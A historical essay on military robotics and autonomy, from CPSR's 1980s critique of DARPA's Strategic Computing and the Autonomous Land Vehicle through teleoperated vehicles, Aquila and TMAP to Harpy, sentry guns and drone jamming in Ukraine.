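Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) applied some of these arguments to DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. The group began as an electronic discussion at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in October 1981, among people worried about nuclear war. It became a formal organisation in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan's speech. Three members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, assessed the programme in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1984. Cooper replied in a letter the following month.

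One of the two main objections that Roland and Shiman record from CPSR was that researchers could not separate basic science from weapons, because DARPA had organised the programme around military applications. Someone who designed a faster chip or improved a vision program might be helping to build what the group called "killer robots".

The other objection was to the robots' autonomy. CPSR's members expected the autonomous land vehicle, which DARPA presented mainly as a scout, to become a robot tank. They asked who would program its rules of engagement, and what computer would recognise friendly soldiers in its sights or women and children in its path. They doubted any AI in the foreseeable future could make such distinctions. Ornstein said the field had been "full of false promises and hype".

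They also asked whether people should design machines with the power to make life-and-death decisions at all. Everett and Brooks had not raised this objection in principle. Better cameras could one day resolve the doubt about whether a machine can recognise a child, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should not decide to kill even a correctly identified enemy soldier.

CPSR was right that some planners wanted armed robots. DARPA's plan listed weapons delivery among the missions for autonomous vehicles, and Herzfeld's group wanted vehicles that would attack by themselves. But DARPA had not decided to build an armed robot, and it could reasonably reply that its three planned demonstrations left the important decisions to people.

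The group's members were also suspicious of the connection with missile defence. Cooper had given the Strategic Defense Initiative its name, and DARPA had housed part of the work, so many people thought some of its cost was hidden in Strategic Computing. There was some technical basis for linking the programmes. Perry and Adams wrote that the computer technology DARPA was already planning for other purposes would meet most of the needs of missile defence. But they did not think the defence needed AI, the part of Strategic Computing that most alarmed CPSR.

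Borning saw another sign of a link to nuclear war in DARPA's requirement that some computers withstand high levels of radiation. This is weaker evidence, because computers in space also have to survive natural radiation. Like Everett, he doubted that a battle management system would cope with surprises.

DARPA's strongest supporters saw the same features differently. Cooper told Congress in June 1983 that the armed forces had little use for existing supercomputers, which mostly did scientific arithmetic. He wanted machines that could process symbols and finally make AI practical. According to Roland and Shiman, opposition from CPSR improved the programme's reputation in the Pentagon, where officers, like CPSR, saw the possibility of fighting robots, but welcomed it. Most computer researchers also accepted the programme, which brought new money without taking any from existing projects. Universities,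 new AI companies and the aerospace firm Martin Marietta competed for a share.

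## What did the robot vehicles of the 1980s show about remote control?

Martin Marietta became the main contractor for DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), which CPSR's members feared would turn into a robot tank. In the same years, the Naval Ocean Systems Center built vehicles for the Marine Corps that a person drove from several kilometres away, and the Army tested small robots armed with missiles. The remotely driven vehicles crossed rough country much faster than the ALV, and they could fire weapons because a person aimed them. But they depended on a cable or a radio link, and an enemy could cut the cable or jam the radio.

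### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The ALV's eight-wheeled chassis could reach about 72 km/h on a highway and 29 km/h on rough ground. It carried a colour video camera, a laser scanner that measured distances, and six racks of electronics in an air-conditioned shelter. DARPA required all the computing to take place on board, which neither Shakey nor the Stanford Cart had achieved.

To follow a road, the vehicle's programs repeated this cycle:

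1. Sort the dots in the camera picture into "road" and "not road" by their colour.
2. Find the edges of the road and build a simple model of the scene ahead.
3. Choose a path through the scene towards the goal.
4. Steer along it.

The first step caused much of the trouble. Engineers had to adjust the original colour program by hand for each road and each kind of light. Gage gives the results of the main demonstrations:

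| Year | Course | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1 km of straight road | 3 km/h |
| 1986 | 4.5 km of road with sharp curves and different surfaces | 10 km/h |
| 1987 | 4.5 km of road with shadows, obstacles, and different surfaces and widths | 14.5 km/h on average, 21 km/h at most |
| 1987 | 0.6 km of rolling ground with ditches, rocks and trees | Up to 3 km/h |

The vehicle's average road speed in 1987 was about 3,600 times that of the Stanford Cart. This was still only a fifth of the speed its chassis could reach on a highway, so the sensors and programs limited its speed.

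The laser scanner shows why. At 14.5 km/h, the ALV covered about four metres a second. Gage reports that the scanner took one to two seconds to produce each set of distances, so the vehicle moved four to eight metres between scans. The National Research Council's 2002 study of Army ground vehicles gives a faster rate of two scans a second, which would reduce the gap to two metres. It also puts the scanner's range at 20 metres, or about five seconds of driving, which left time for at least two scans of an obstacle before the vehicle reached it.

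DARPA wanted a robot vehicle to reach 80 km/h on roads by 1990. At that speed a vehicle covers 22 metres a second, so it could pass an obstacle that had been beyond its scanner's range less than a second before. A faster computer would not have solved this without a longer-range scanner.

The program that detected obstacles worked on fairly level roads but was less reliable in open country, where the ground rises and falls. It assumed that the ground was flat and treated any cluster of points far enough above this imaginary surface as something to avoid. It could not find a ditch this way, because a ditch has nothing sticking up, and it treated a dense bush as a solid obstacle even if the vehicle could have pushed through it.

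In August 1987 the ALV made what the National Research Council calls the first autonomous cross-country drive based on sensor data. In trials over the following year, it travelled several kilometres at a time across steep slopes and between rocks and scrub oaks, at 3.5 to 5 km/h, a little faster than the speed Gage gives for the 1987 demonstration. A person drove a pickup truck over the same course at 10 km/h, so the ALV's speed seems fairly good. But it completed only about 75 per cent of its runs, and the engineers had chosen routes that avoided obstacles too small for it to detect.

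The ALV could reliably detect only obstacles at least 60 to 90 centimetres high. It occasionally noticed members of the team and steered around them, but a person lying in the grass would have been too low to detect reliably. Nobody in the programme had yet worked on recognising features that matter to soldiers, such as a line of trees where an enemy might hide, so the ALV was further from being a useful scout than its speed suggests.

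Early in 1988 DARPA stopped organising demonstrations of military uses and turned the ALV over to experiments on off-road navigation. The Army and DARPA had paid General Dynamics and FMC Corporation to adapt the ALV's methods to vehicles better suited to military work, and the companies had demonstrated the results in 1987.

### Robots in familiar surroundings

Some much cheaper robots found their own way indoors. Between 1980 and 1982, a naval officer, H. R. Everett, built a security robot called ROBART I for his thesis, with about $8,000 of his own money. (He is not the Robert Everett who criticised DARPA's plans in 1984.) ROBART I patrolled Everett's house in California. It could not measure its exact position, so it found a room by driving along the hallway and counting open doorways.

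Its successor, ROBART II, used a map divided into squares three inches (about 8 centimetres) across. If its sonar detected an unexpected object within 22 inches (56 centimetres), it stopped, marked the object on the map and planned a new path. *A Pictorial History of the Code 717 Unmanned Systems Group* (Everett, 2016) records 53 live demonstrations by this robot in 1987.

A building is much easier to operate in than a battlefield because the floor is flat, the walls don't move and the owner can change the layout to suit the robot. Gage makes the same point about guarding a site, and adds that robots don't get bored on a long watch or collude with thieves. ROBART II carried sensors to detect intruders but did not have to decide whether to shoot them. SRI's Light Fighting Sentry was meant to carry a rifle and stand guard outdoors in unfamiliar terrain.

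The Naval Ocean Systems Center also tried autonomy outdoors. Its Ground Surveillance Robot, a seven-ton armoured carrier from the Vietnam era, was meant to cross unknown country to a chosen destination. In 1986 it autonomously followed another vehicle and a walking person, but it never navigated from one point to another, and the engineers never finished its planning or colour-vision programs. The Marine Corps ended the project in 1987 to spend its limited money on remotely driven vehicles, which it expected to have sooner.

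### Driving a vehicle from somewhere else

The Marine Corps already had evidence that remote driving worked. From 1983 to 1985, the center's laboratory in Hawaii developed a teleoperated dune buggy. Two cameras sat where the driver's head would be, and the operator wore a helmet with a small screen for each eye. When the operator looked left, a sensor measured the helmet's movement and a motor turned the cameras left. The control van had a steering wheel, pedals and gear lever in the usual places. The idea was that any marine who could drive a dune buggy could drive this one with very little training.

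Operators drove the vehicle over a set course by day and night at up to 30 miles an hour (48 km/h). This was about ten times the ALV's best cross-country speed, though the comparison is rough because the courses differed. At night the cameras produced only coarse black-and-white pictures, but the slight difference between the two views helped the drivers judge depth.

The buggy also carried an M60 machine gun on its roll bar, with another camera attached to the gunsight. In live-fire exercises, an operator two to four kilometres away aimed and fired the gun. The engineers did not need a program that could recognise an enemy, because the operator looked at the camera picture and decided what to shoot.

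The next machine, the TeleOperated Vehicle (TOV), was a Humvee, the Army's standard light truck, with similar cameras and controls. A fibre-optic cable up to 30 kilometres long connected it to a shelter on the back of another Humvee. The shelter had stations for three operators and a supervisor. In one steering test, drivers had to pass through 11 gates, each nine feet (2.7 metres) wide. Field trials at Camp Pendleton in California began in May 1988 and included fast cross-country driving, long-range observation and remote firing of a heavy machine gun.

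The TOV's most useful job was finding targets for weapons elsewhere. An attack worked like this:

1. The operator parks the vehicle behind a hill and raises a mast up to 12 feet (3.7 metres) to look over the top.
2. The operator searches for a target with a zoom camera or a thermal imager, which shows differences in heat.
3. The operator points a laser at the target.
4. Someone fires a guided missile or shell from another position, and it homes in on the spot of laser light.

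In demonstrations in September 1989, the TOV system scored eight direct hits with Hellfire missiles and four with Copperhead artillery shells, without a miss, according to H. R. Everett, who was the project's chief engineer. The shots took place on a test range in front of invited guests, with nobody shooting back or jamming the signals. Twelve shots are also too few to show how reliable the system was. A system that missed one shot in five would still hit 12 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time. The demonstrations are much better evidence that an operator could find and mark a target from a safe distance, a task Herzfeld's attack vehicles were supposed to do without human help.

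### What the link costs

A remote-controlled vehicle still needs a driver, who works from a safer place and needs good video all the time. The engineers chose fibre-optic cable because it carries a lot of video, works when the vehicle is behind a hill, and emits no radio signal that an enemy could intercept or trace.

A cable can also snag, break or run out. The TOV unreeled its cable as it drove, since dragging 30 kilometres of cable across country would have damaged it and slowed the vehicle. The center then built a separate vehicle to collect the cable. A small flying machine from the same laboratory, the Airborne Remotely Operated Device, carried five kilometres of fibre, enough for a one-way flight of five kilometres but a round trip of only two.

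Remote control by cable works better where nobody is trying to cut the cable. The Navy's Advanced Tethered Vehicle was an undersea machine with two mechanical arms. Its cable was 23,000 feet (7 kilometres) long and contained three optical fibres, any one of which could carry the signals. In 1990 the vehicle made 21 dives, as deep as 20,600 feet (6.3 kilometres), and met all its reliability targets.

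A vehicle controlled by radio needs no cable, but radio cannot easily carry as much video. Each colour picture from a camera like the ALV's contained about 250,000 dots at 24 bits each, or 6 million bits. At the normal television rate of 30 pictures a second, one camera would produce about 180 million bits a second, and adding a second camera to show depth would double that.

A later project called GECKO, which Gage describes, tried to send far less data. It compressed the video by up to 50 to 1 and sent between three pictures a second and one every three seconds. With the same camera, the faster rate would need about 360,000 bits a second, a 500th of the original amount.

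The vehicle keeps moving between pictures. The distance it covers is simply its speed multiplied by the delay:

| Speed | One-third of a second | One second | Three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.9 m | 2.8 m | 8 m |
| 30 km/h | 2.8 m | 8 m | 25 m |
| 48 km/h | 4.4 m | 13 m | 40 m |

An operator driving the dune buggy at its top speed with one picture every three seconds might therefore not see a ditch until the buggy had fallen into it. Even with smooth video, if the picture arrives half a second late and the operator takes another second to brake, the buggy travels 20 metres before it starts to slow down.

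GECKO avoided this by letting the vehicle do some of the steering. The operator marked a path on the screen and the vehicle followed it, as in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's scheme for Mars rovers. A weak radio link can make an operator wait, much as the distance to Mars does, so supervisory control was a way to save bandwidth as well as the operator's effort.

Shorter delays also caused problems. When dune buggy operators turned their heads, the cameras and video lagged slightly behind. What the operators saw then didn't match the movement they felt, and some became dizzy. The helmet display made driving feel natural, but it also made small lags matter, since an ordinary screen doesn't have to follow the operator's head.

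### Aquila

The Army learned its most expensive lesson about remote control from Aquila, a small, propeller-driven remotely piloted vehicle (RPV). Aquila was meant to fly over enemy territory, find targets that observers on the ground could not see, and direct artillery at them. It weighed about 265 pounds (120 kilograms) and could fly for up to three hours. It was launched by catapult and landed by flying into a net. It followed a preprogrammed course while operators watched the pictures from its television camera, and they could change the course during the flight.

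The Army tested Aquila with military crews at Fort Hood in Texas from November 1986 to March 1987. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, then examined the results. The table gives figures from GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) for the main phase of the test.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Launch within an hour of the order | 36 of 105 flights |
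| Complete the flight, once launched | 84 per cent |
| Detect groups of armoured vehicles | 237 of 1,567 groups (15.1 per cent) |
| Hit detected targets with laser-guided shells | 13 of 17 shells |
| Complete every part of the mission | 7 of 105 flights |

Flying the aircraft was therefore one of the easier parts. The crews had much more trouble launching it and finding anything with it. They detected 22.7 per cent of the moving groups but only 12.3 per cent of the stationary ones. Camouflage explains some of this, but the crews found just 22 per cent of stationary vehicles even when they had no camouflage.

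Test officials compared the search to looking at a landscape through a soda straw. A camera with a narrow view shows a distant vehicle clearly but leaves out nearly everything around it, so the operator has to search one small patch at a time. The officials thought crews would have found more if they had searched more methodically and pointed the camera at better angles.

The Army had given Aquila a radio link that resisted jamming. The link appeared to work well against enemy interference, but it also reduced the quality of the video, which made it harder for operators to find targets.

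According to a draft report by the Army's Human Engineering Laboratory, the ground station might give operators more work than they could manage. Some displays gave false information, and the aircraft sometimes flew in directions that did not match its commands. When the link failed, operators lost any useful control of the aircraft, but they did not immediately notice. They often did not know where the aircraft was or how to find it.

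GAO also criticised the Army's standards. For an attack on a stationary target with ordinary shells, the Army required an 80 per cent chance of launching on time, a 70 per cent chance of completing the flight, a 30 per cent chance of detecting the target and an 85 per cent chance of directing the shells accurately. An aircraft that exactly met all four standards would complete the mission only about 14 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.85). The Army had not worked out whether this would make Aquila worth having.

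The Department of Defense called some of GAO's criticism unduly harsh. It argued that Aquila was the most advanced RPV available and that many of the problems came from soldiers who did not yet know how to use it. GAO agreed that training could help but blamed the most serious problems on the equipment. The record mostly supports GAO, because hardware caused 336 of the 446 faults and other incidents in the main phase. The test was also easier than a war in some ways. Crews flew only by day, the Texas site had less rugged ground and thinner vegetation than central Europe, and GAO's mission figures did not allow for aircraft an enemy might shoot down. In a separate part of the test, a simulated air-defence weapon tracked and locked onto Aquila with some consistency.

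Many of these faults had little to do with remote control, since a crewed aircraft can also have a bad launcher or an unreliable engine. Aquila's results are strong evidence that the Army's system was not ready, but weaker evidence about RPVs in general. The low detection rate matters beyond Aquila because an operator kept at the trigger to tell friend from foe, as with SRI's simpler sentry, may not even find the target through a poor camera.

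The Army abandoned Aquila in 1987. Ten years later, GAO told Congress that the program had cost more than $1 billion, compared with an original development estimate of $123 million.

### Armed robots and the vote in Congress

The Army's Missile Command began studying battlefield robots in 1982. Its first aim was to let a soldier fire a shoulder-launched anti-tank missile without holding it. In 1984, Grumman built a small vehicle for this purpose, the Robotic Ranger, and fired a missile from it by remote control.

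Another company, Robot Defense Systems, built an outdoor sentry called the PROWLER on a six-wheeled diesel chassis. It could patrol a preprogrammed path and avoid some obstacles. It sent video by microwave radio to an operator, who could override its computers. In an Army test in October 1984, it followed a fence by itself, although the testers had modified the fence slightly. In 1985, operators remotely fired missiles and a machine gun from it. The company went out of business the following year.

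The PROWLER was the closest that these projects came to SRI's sentry. Its computer could drive, but a person fired the weapons.

These trials led to the Teleoperated Mobile Anti-Armor Platform, or TMAP. An operator with a joystick would control a small vehicle through a fibre-optic cable and use it to attack tanks. The Army bought prototypes from Grumman and Martin Marietta in 1987 and 1988.

Members of a committee that reviewed Army robotics for the National Academies watched the Robotic Ranger at Fort Benning, Georgia, in June 1986 and were enthusiastic. The committee thought large numbers of cheap, expendable robots could offset the Soviet bloc's advantage in tanks. It suggested that such robots might also have a profound effect on American nuclear strategy, presumably because an army that could stop tanks with conventional weapons would have less need to threaten nuclear attack. These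 were high expectations for a vehicle tethered by a cable, which the committee itself called a "major deficiency" because it had a short range and could easily tangle or break.

In December 1987 Congress stopped the Army from arming TMAP, but accounts differ on how broad the restriction was. Gage writes that Congress prohibited placing weapons on robots. *TMAP [Teleoperated Mobile Antiarmor Platform]*, a paper from the time about the Martin Marietta vehicle, also attributes the removal of the vehicle's weapons to Congress. H. R. Everett describes a narrower restriction on using funds to acquire and evaluate new weapons mounted on robots. He quotes Finkelstein, who in 2010 traced the decision to a congressional staff member who thought the TMAP vehicles were too small and weak to carry anti-tank weapons. Finkelstein called the idea of a general ban on armed robots an "urban legend".

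The engineers' next steps fit the narrower account better. An operator fired the TOV's machine gun by remote control in the field trials that began in May 1988, five months after the decision in Congress. The restriction still had wider effects. Because of it, the programme manager had the machine gun removed from the second TOV just before the September 1989 demonstrations. The Hellfire missiles in those demonstrations came from a separate launcher vehicle on a nearby hill. Everett attributes this arrangement to both the restriction and the need to save time and money.

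Finkelstein gave this explanation more than 20 years later, and it concerns what one staff member believed, so it does not establish why Congress as a whole agreed. It is plausible, since a small vehicle on a fibre-optic cable was an unlikely rival to a tank. These accounts give no sign that Congress was worried about machines choosing whom to kill, which would have been a strange reason to disarm TMAP because a soldier would have aimed and fired its weapons. The decision is therefore poor evidence of an early American ban on autonomous weapons.

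It is also unclear when the restriction ended, but it was still influencing decisions in September 1989. The Army meanwhile gave TMAP other work, such as reconnaissance, and changed the name to match while keeping the initials. Gage calls it the Teleoperated Mobile All-Purpose Platform, while the paper on the Martin Marietta vehicle calls it the Tactical Multipurpose Automated Platform. That paper still listed attacks on tanks and aircraft among the jobs the vehicle could do with minimal modification. In 1989 a TMAP used its laser to mark a target for a Hellfire missile.

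### What the reviewers recommended

The committee that admired the Robotic Ranger was less impressed by the ALV. When its members visited Martin Marietta in August 1986, the vehicle was avoiding bales of hay on flat ground. They judged it a long-term solution with no useful short-term applications. They concluded in their review, which describes the Army's projects as of June 1987, that teleoperation "still appears to be the answer for the immediate future".

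The National Academies' committee therefore wanted the Army to improve remote control. It recommended research on secure radio links to replace the cable, including signals sent in short bursts or spread across many frequencies. It also wanted better depth vision, after experienced operators had described how hard it was to judge distances on a screen. It wanted electronic maps because soldiers often had difficulty reading paper ones. Better sensors for finding targets would reduce the need for constant video, since a vehicle could then pick out a likely tank by itself. The committee thought most of the Army's projects would take 10 to 15 years to produce usable equipment with the planned funding, or five years with enough money.

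Some of this help for drivers arrived in the early 1990s. In tests in California in 1992, soldiers and marines drove faster and on steeper slopes when they had depth vision and symbols showing how far their vehicle was tilting. In another demonstration that year, according to the National Research Council, a vehicle with two cameras detected obstacles and stopped by itself at up to 10 miles an hour (16 km/h), but it could not yet steer around them. Stopping for obstacles is much easier than driving across country, and it protects the vehicle from the mistakes that a delayed picture causes.

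The Air Force asked for its own review in 1987, and the National Research Council published it in June 1989 as *Advanced Robotics for Air Force Operations*. The committee found that the Air Force was "not aggressively using or developing robotics technology" and had nobody in charge of promoting it. This was partly because the country was at peace and the service had enough people. The committee recommended using robots to service aircraft, handle munitions and guard bases, and in wartime to repair runways and decontaminate people. It warned that rushing unfinished systems into service could make people reluctant to accept robots later, a problem the Army had already met with Aquila.

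The Air Force committee expected people to keep a significant role in the high-level supervision of remote robots. This conclusion applied more to ground crews and depots than to combat. The study excluded remotely piloted vehicles, guided weapons and AI because the Air Force was developing them separately, so its recommendations do not show what the service thought about letting machines attack.

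Congress was more concerned about duplication. For the 1990 financial year, it had the Pentagon bring the services' ground robot projects together under one office, which ended several of them. The Department of Defense set out plans for the rest in its *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Master Plan* of July 1992. It judged that teleoperation was already feasible but autonomous operation was not, "except for a few highly structured applications". Runway repair, for example, could be more automated because the robot would work in a known place, with simpler navigation and communication.

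The main project was a small reconnaissance vehicle for the Army and Marine Corps. The planners wanted to buy about 1,200 and have the first in service by 1998. An operator would drive it remotely, with some help from its computers, and use it to watch the enemy, detect chemical weapons and mark targets with a laser. It would carry no weapons, though the planners listed attacking targets among the possible uses of ground robots. They hoped to have the technology for supervised vehicles ready by 2000 and to be able to field autonomous ones by 2010.

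## How well did the early forecasts hold up?

In 2002, two years after the Pentagon had hoped to have supervised vehicles ready, most American ground robots still needed someone to steer them. The National Research Council's list of what the armed forces had at the time included remote-controlled robots for bomb disposal and a small one called Matilda for checking caves. It also included the Panther, an M60 tank that American forces drove by remote control to clear mines in Bosnia. An outdoor guard robot was still in development, and its designers wanted one person to look after up to 32 of them.

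McMillan and McPhee (2014), in *An Analysis of the First Fifteen Years of the Department of Defense*, compared the Pentagon's plans for ground robots from 1991 to 2004 and found schedule overruns. They also found that the services built these robots to protect troops more than for any other purpose. The early studies were therefore right about one of the main reasons for buying robots, even where their dates were wrong.

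The table compares six forecasts with the first systems that came close to them. "Fielded" means that troops used the system in operations or a country bought it for service. Herzfeld's aircraft has two rows because two very different weapons each did part of its job.

| Forecast | Nearest system | Status | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 1982: a mine clearer that finds its own path, finished by 1996 | Panther, late 1990s | Fielded | Drove it by remote control |
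| Brown and colleagues, 1982: a walking, armed sentry, finished by 2007 | SGR-A1 sentry gun, 2006 | Prototype, then a border trial in 2010 | Installed it and, according to its maker, gave the order to fire |
| DARPA, 1983: 80 km/h on roads by 1990 | ALVINN, 1991 | Prototype | Taught it by driving |
| Herzfeld's group, 1984: a land scout at up to 60 km/h within ten years | Stanley, 2005 | Prototype | Chose the route beforehand |
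| Herzfeld's group, 1984: an attack aircraft ready to demonstrate by the early 1990s | Harpy, about 1990 | Fielded | Chose the search area and the types of radar to attack |
| The same aircraft, used against vehicles and people | Armed Predator, 2001 | Fielded | Flew it, identified the target and fired |
| Department of Defense, 1992: a reconnaissance vehicle in service by 1998 | Matilda, by 2002 | Fielded, but much smaller | Steered it and watched the video |

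### Driving took about twice as long as expected

In March 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across 229 kilometres of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The one that got furthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after about 12 kilometres. DARPA held another race in October 2005, over 212 kilometres, and five vehicles finished. Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. It averaged 31 km/h and briefly reached 61 km/h.

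Herzfeld's group had expected a scout with that top speed within ten years, by 1994. Stanley came after 21 years and still could not have done a scout's job. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a computer file with nearly 3,000 points along the route and the speed limits. The race's organisers had already checked that the route was passable, which the scout was supposed to find out for itself. Stanley also did not have to hide or recognise a tank.

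Progress was much closer to schedule on roads than off them. DARPA had aimed for 80 km/h on roads by 1990, and according to the National Research Council, a system called ALVINN passed that speed in 1991. This somewhat overstates the progress, because ALVINN only followed the road, while DARPA's plan also called for avoiding obstacles. Off the road, DARPA had aimed for 10 km/h by 1989, and the Autonomous Land Vehicle had managed at most half of that.

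SRI's forecast for driving was better than either of these. Brown and colleagues estimated that the vision needed for navigation would be ready between 1988 and 2000, depending on the terrain, after 500 person-years of research. ALVINN falls inside that range, and Stanley came only five years after it. SRI was also right that a mine clearer would be useful sooner than an armed sentry, though only remote-controlled mine clearers arrived. A heavy roller like the Panther's sets mines off by pressing on them, so it doesn't have to find each one.

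### Rules that people wrote and vision that computers learned

Some of the delay came from the choice of methods. SRI divided its 97 research topics among 11 headings, including action planning (16 topics), expert systems (13) and computer vision (12), but had no heading for learning from examples. DARPA's plan for its land vehicle also relied on thousands of hand-written rules. Both plans were based on the assumption that if engineers wrote down enough knowledge, a computer could use it to reason about how to travel across country. The National Research Council later concluded that "what a robot can do is driven primarily by what it can see".

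People are bad at writing rules for seeing. A mechanic can explain how to diagnose an engine, but hardly anyone can explain how they know which part of a muddy scene is the road. This is one reason engineers had to keep adjusting the Autonomous Land Vehicle's road-finding program by hand.

ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon, learned from a driver instead. It was a neural network, a program made of simple connected units whose connections change in strength during training. It used a camera picture of only 30 by 32 dots to choose a steering direction. While a person drove for a few minutes, the training program compared the network's steering with the driver's and adjusted the connections to reduce the difference. A good driver rarely drifts off course, so the network would have seen few examples of how to recover. Pomerleau therefore used a computer to shift the pictures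 sideways and paired each one with the steering that would bring the vehicle back.

Learning also helped Stanley compensate for the short range of its lasers, a problem that had limited the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The lasers could reliably detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for driving at about 40 km/h. Stanley's program recorded the colour of ground that the lasers had found to be smooth, then searched the camera picture for similar ground up to about 70 metres away. It kept updating the recorded colour as the desert changed. If the distant ground didn't match, Stanley slowed down.

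Hand-written vision programs could also be fast if the surroundings were simple enough. In the late 1980s, engineers at the Bundeswehr University in Munich drove a vehicle at 100 km/h on the autobahn with programs that looked for the edges of the road and a few other features. The system didn't detect obstacles, and shadows, puddles or dirt on the markings could confuse it. The advantage of learning was that engineers could adapt a vehicle to a new kind of road by driving on it, without rewriting the program.

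The Munich vehicle's 12 computers each carried out about 10 million instructions a second, for a total of about 120 million. DARPA had estimated that its own vehicle would need at least 10 billion a second for vision. The Munich vehicle's performance supports Everett's doubts about the need for much faster computers, but only for narrow tasks. Modern programs that recognise many kinds of object often use trillions of operations a second, so DARPA's estimate was too low for vision in general.

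Engineers also changed how robots planned. Shakey had worked out a plan before carrying it out, so it stood still most of the time. By the late 1980s, researchers were connecting sensors directly to simple reactions, such as turning away from an obstacle, and using a planner only for larger goals. The planner in such a vehicle might take minutes to make each decision, while the reactions run several times a second. The National Research Council judged that ground vehicles could not have reached their 2002 performance without this combination of planning and reactions.

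A learned vision system can also fail in a way that resembles a missing rule. Pomerleau's vehicle once swerved as it approached a bridge. He later worked out that the network had been using the grass at the roadside as its guide, and the bridge had none. The network had picked up this habit without being programmed to, so nobody knew to correct it. With a rule-based system, an engineer can at least read the rules and look for what is missing.

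Better computer vision has only partly solved the hardest problem SRI identified, telling friend from foe. Computers are now much better at recognising people and tanks, but deciding which side they are on often takes information that is not in the picture.

### Weapons found radars before robots could find a road

Herzfeld's group pointed out that machines could move more easily through air and water than over land, where they had to deal with rough ground and many obstacles. This was a good guide to where autonomous vehicles would come first. But the two American uncrewed aircraft that the group described as well along in development, the Army's Aquila and the Air Force's Pave Tiger, never entered service.

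The weapon that came closest to its autonomous attack aircraft was Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the late 1980s. Harpy is a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead. Soldiers launch it from a lorry towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there for hours, listening for radar signals and comparing them with a stored list. When a signal matches, Harpy dives at the radar and explodes. People choose the area and the list, but nobody approves each attack.

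Harpy arrived roughly when Herzfeld's group had predicted because it avoided the most difficult part of the forecast. It detects a radar by its transmissions, so it needs no camera or image-recognition software. Phalanx and Captor similarly identify targets by a distinctive speed, course or sound. However, a signal can identify a type of radar without showing who is using it or who is nearby. If both sides own the same model, the people who choose the search area must make sure that none of their own radars are inside it.

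The United States kept a person at the controls for targets that have to be recognised by sight. The Air Force first fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator, a slow reconnaissance aircraft, in a test in February 2001, and used the armed version in Afghanistan that October. A pilot and a sensor operator controlled it by satellite, often from another continent. The signal delay made it unsafe to land the aircraft this way, so a second crew near the runway usually handled landings. Predator did much of what Herzfeld's group had wanted, about ten years late and without the autonomy. Its opponents in Afghanistan could not jam its link or easily shoot it down, an advantage nobody could count on in a war with the Soviet Union.

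Herzfeld's group saw the greatest advantage under water. The first wartime use there came in 2003, when the US Navy sent small unarmed vehicles called REMUS to search the approaches to the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr for mines. The vehicles followed their search patterns without an operator, and people examined the sonar pictures afterwards.

South Korea's SGR-A1 stood in one place, so it matched SRI's simpler version of the sentry, which was supposed to enter development in 1993. Samsung Techwin showed it in 2006, a year before SRI expected the full sentry to be finished. It had a machine gun and could carry a 40-millimetre grenade launcher, almost the weapons SRI had proposed, and it could ask for a password. When the South Korean army tested it on the border with North Korea in 2010, the maker said that the gun could not fire without a soldier's order. Press accounts have also described an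 automatic mode, so it is unclear what the machine could do if soldiers allowed it.

The border is one of the easiest places to use such a gun because hardly anyone is supposed to be there, but a person walking south may be a defector. Samsung claimed that its system could recognise raised arms as surrender, which SRI's design did not offer, but a frightened person in the dark might not raise their arms.

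Weapons gained different kinds of autonomy separately, rather than following the single path to full autonomy that SRI had expected. Around 1990 the Harpy drone could choose a target, though it could not have recognised a road. Stanley, a driverless car that could cross a desert in 2005, had no way to recognise an enemy.

### How drones in Ukraine get round jamming

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides used enormous numbers of remote-controlled aircraft and put great effort into breaking the links that control them. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes how a Ukrainian unit does this. The simplest method is to transmit a stronger signal than the operator's. Another is to imitate the operator and send false commands. For a time, the unit could tell a Russian drone to disconnect and reconnect, and the drone would fail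 to reconnect and fall to the ground.

A drone's program determines what it does when the link fails. Some of the drones turn back to the last place where they had a good signal. The jamming unit would start jamming, wait for the drone to turn round, stop until it came forward again, and repeat this until the drone ran out of fuel. SRI's plan for the sentry didn't say what the machine should do if it lost its radio link, and this example shows why that matters, because an enemy can exploit any fixed response.

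A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming by using a cable, which it unreels behind it from a spool, as the Marine Corps' TeleOperated Vehicle did in 1988. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones made up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. This is surprising because the National Academies, in their review of the Army's robots, had wanted secure radio to replace the cable. A cable's faults matter less for a cheap drone that flies over most obstacles and makes only one trip. The cable also gives the operator a clear picture until impact, which preserves human control.

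The other way is to do more of the work on board the aircraft. Herzfeld's group correctly expected uncrewed aircraft to navigate by GPS, but its signals are weak and easy to jam. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports a Ukrainian adviser's warning that Russia's long-range Geran drones can now compare the ground below with stored pictures. American cruise missiles were already matching camera pictures to stored scenes by the 1991 Gulf War, but now a fairly cheap drone can do it. The method works out where the drone is, and people can still choose the target before launch.

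### How far do machines choose the target?

A more limited kind of automation helps with the last few seconds of an attack, when jamming is often strongest because the jammer is near the target. In an invented example, it works like this:

1. The operator flies the drone by video and sees an armoured vehicle 500 metres away.
2. The operator marks the vehicle on the screen.
3. The onboard program follows the marked patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it.
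4. The radio link fails, and the drone continues to the vehicle without it.

At 100 km/h, the drone covers those 500 metres in 18 seconds. A person has identified the target and decided to attack, but can no longer call it off. If the crew climb out with their hands up in that time, the program will probably not react, because its only task is to track the vehicle.

The next step would be for the program to search for targets by itself. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of military equipment and had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator. This is the manufacturer's own claim, and the number of types is little guide to how often the program is wrong. Even a program that identifies a tank's type correctly could attack the wrong side, because both armies in this war use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72.

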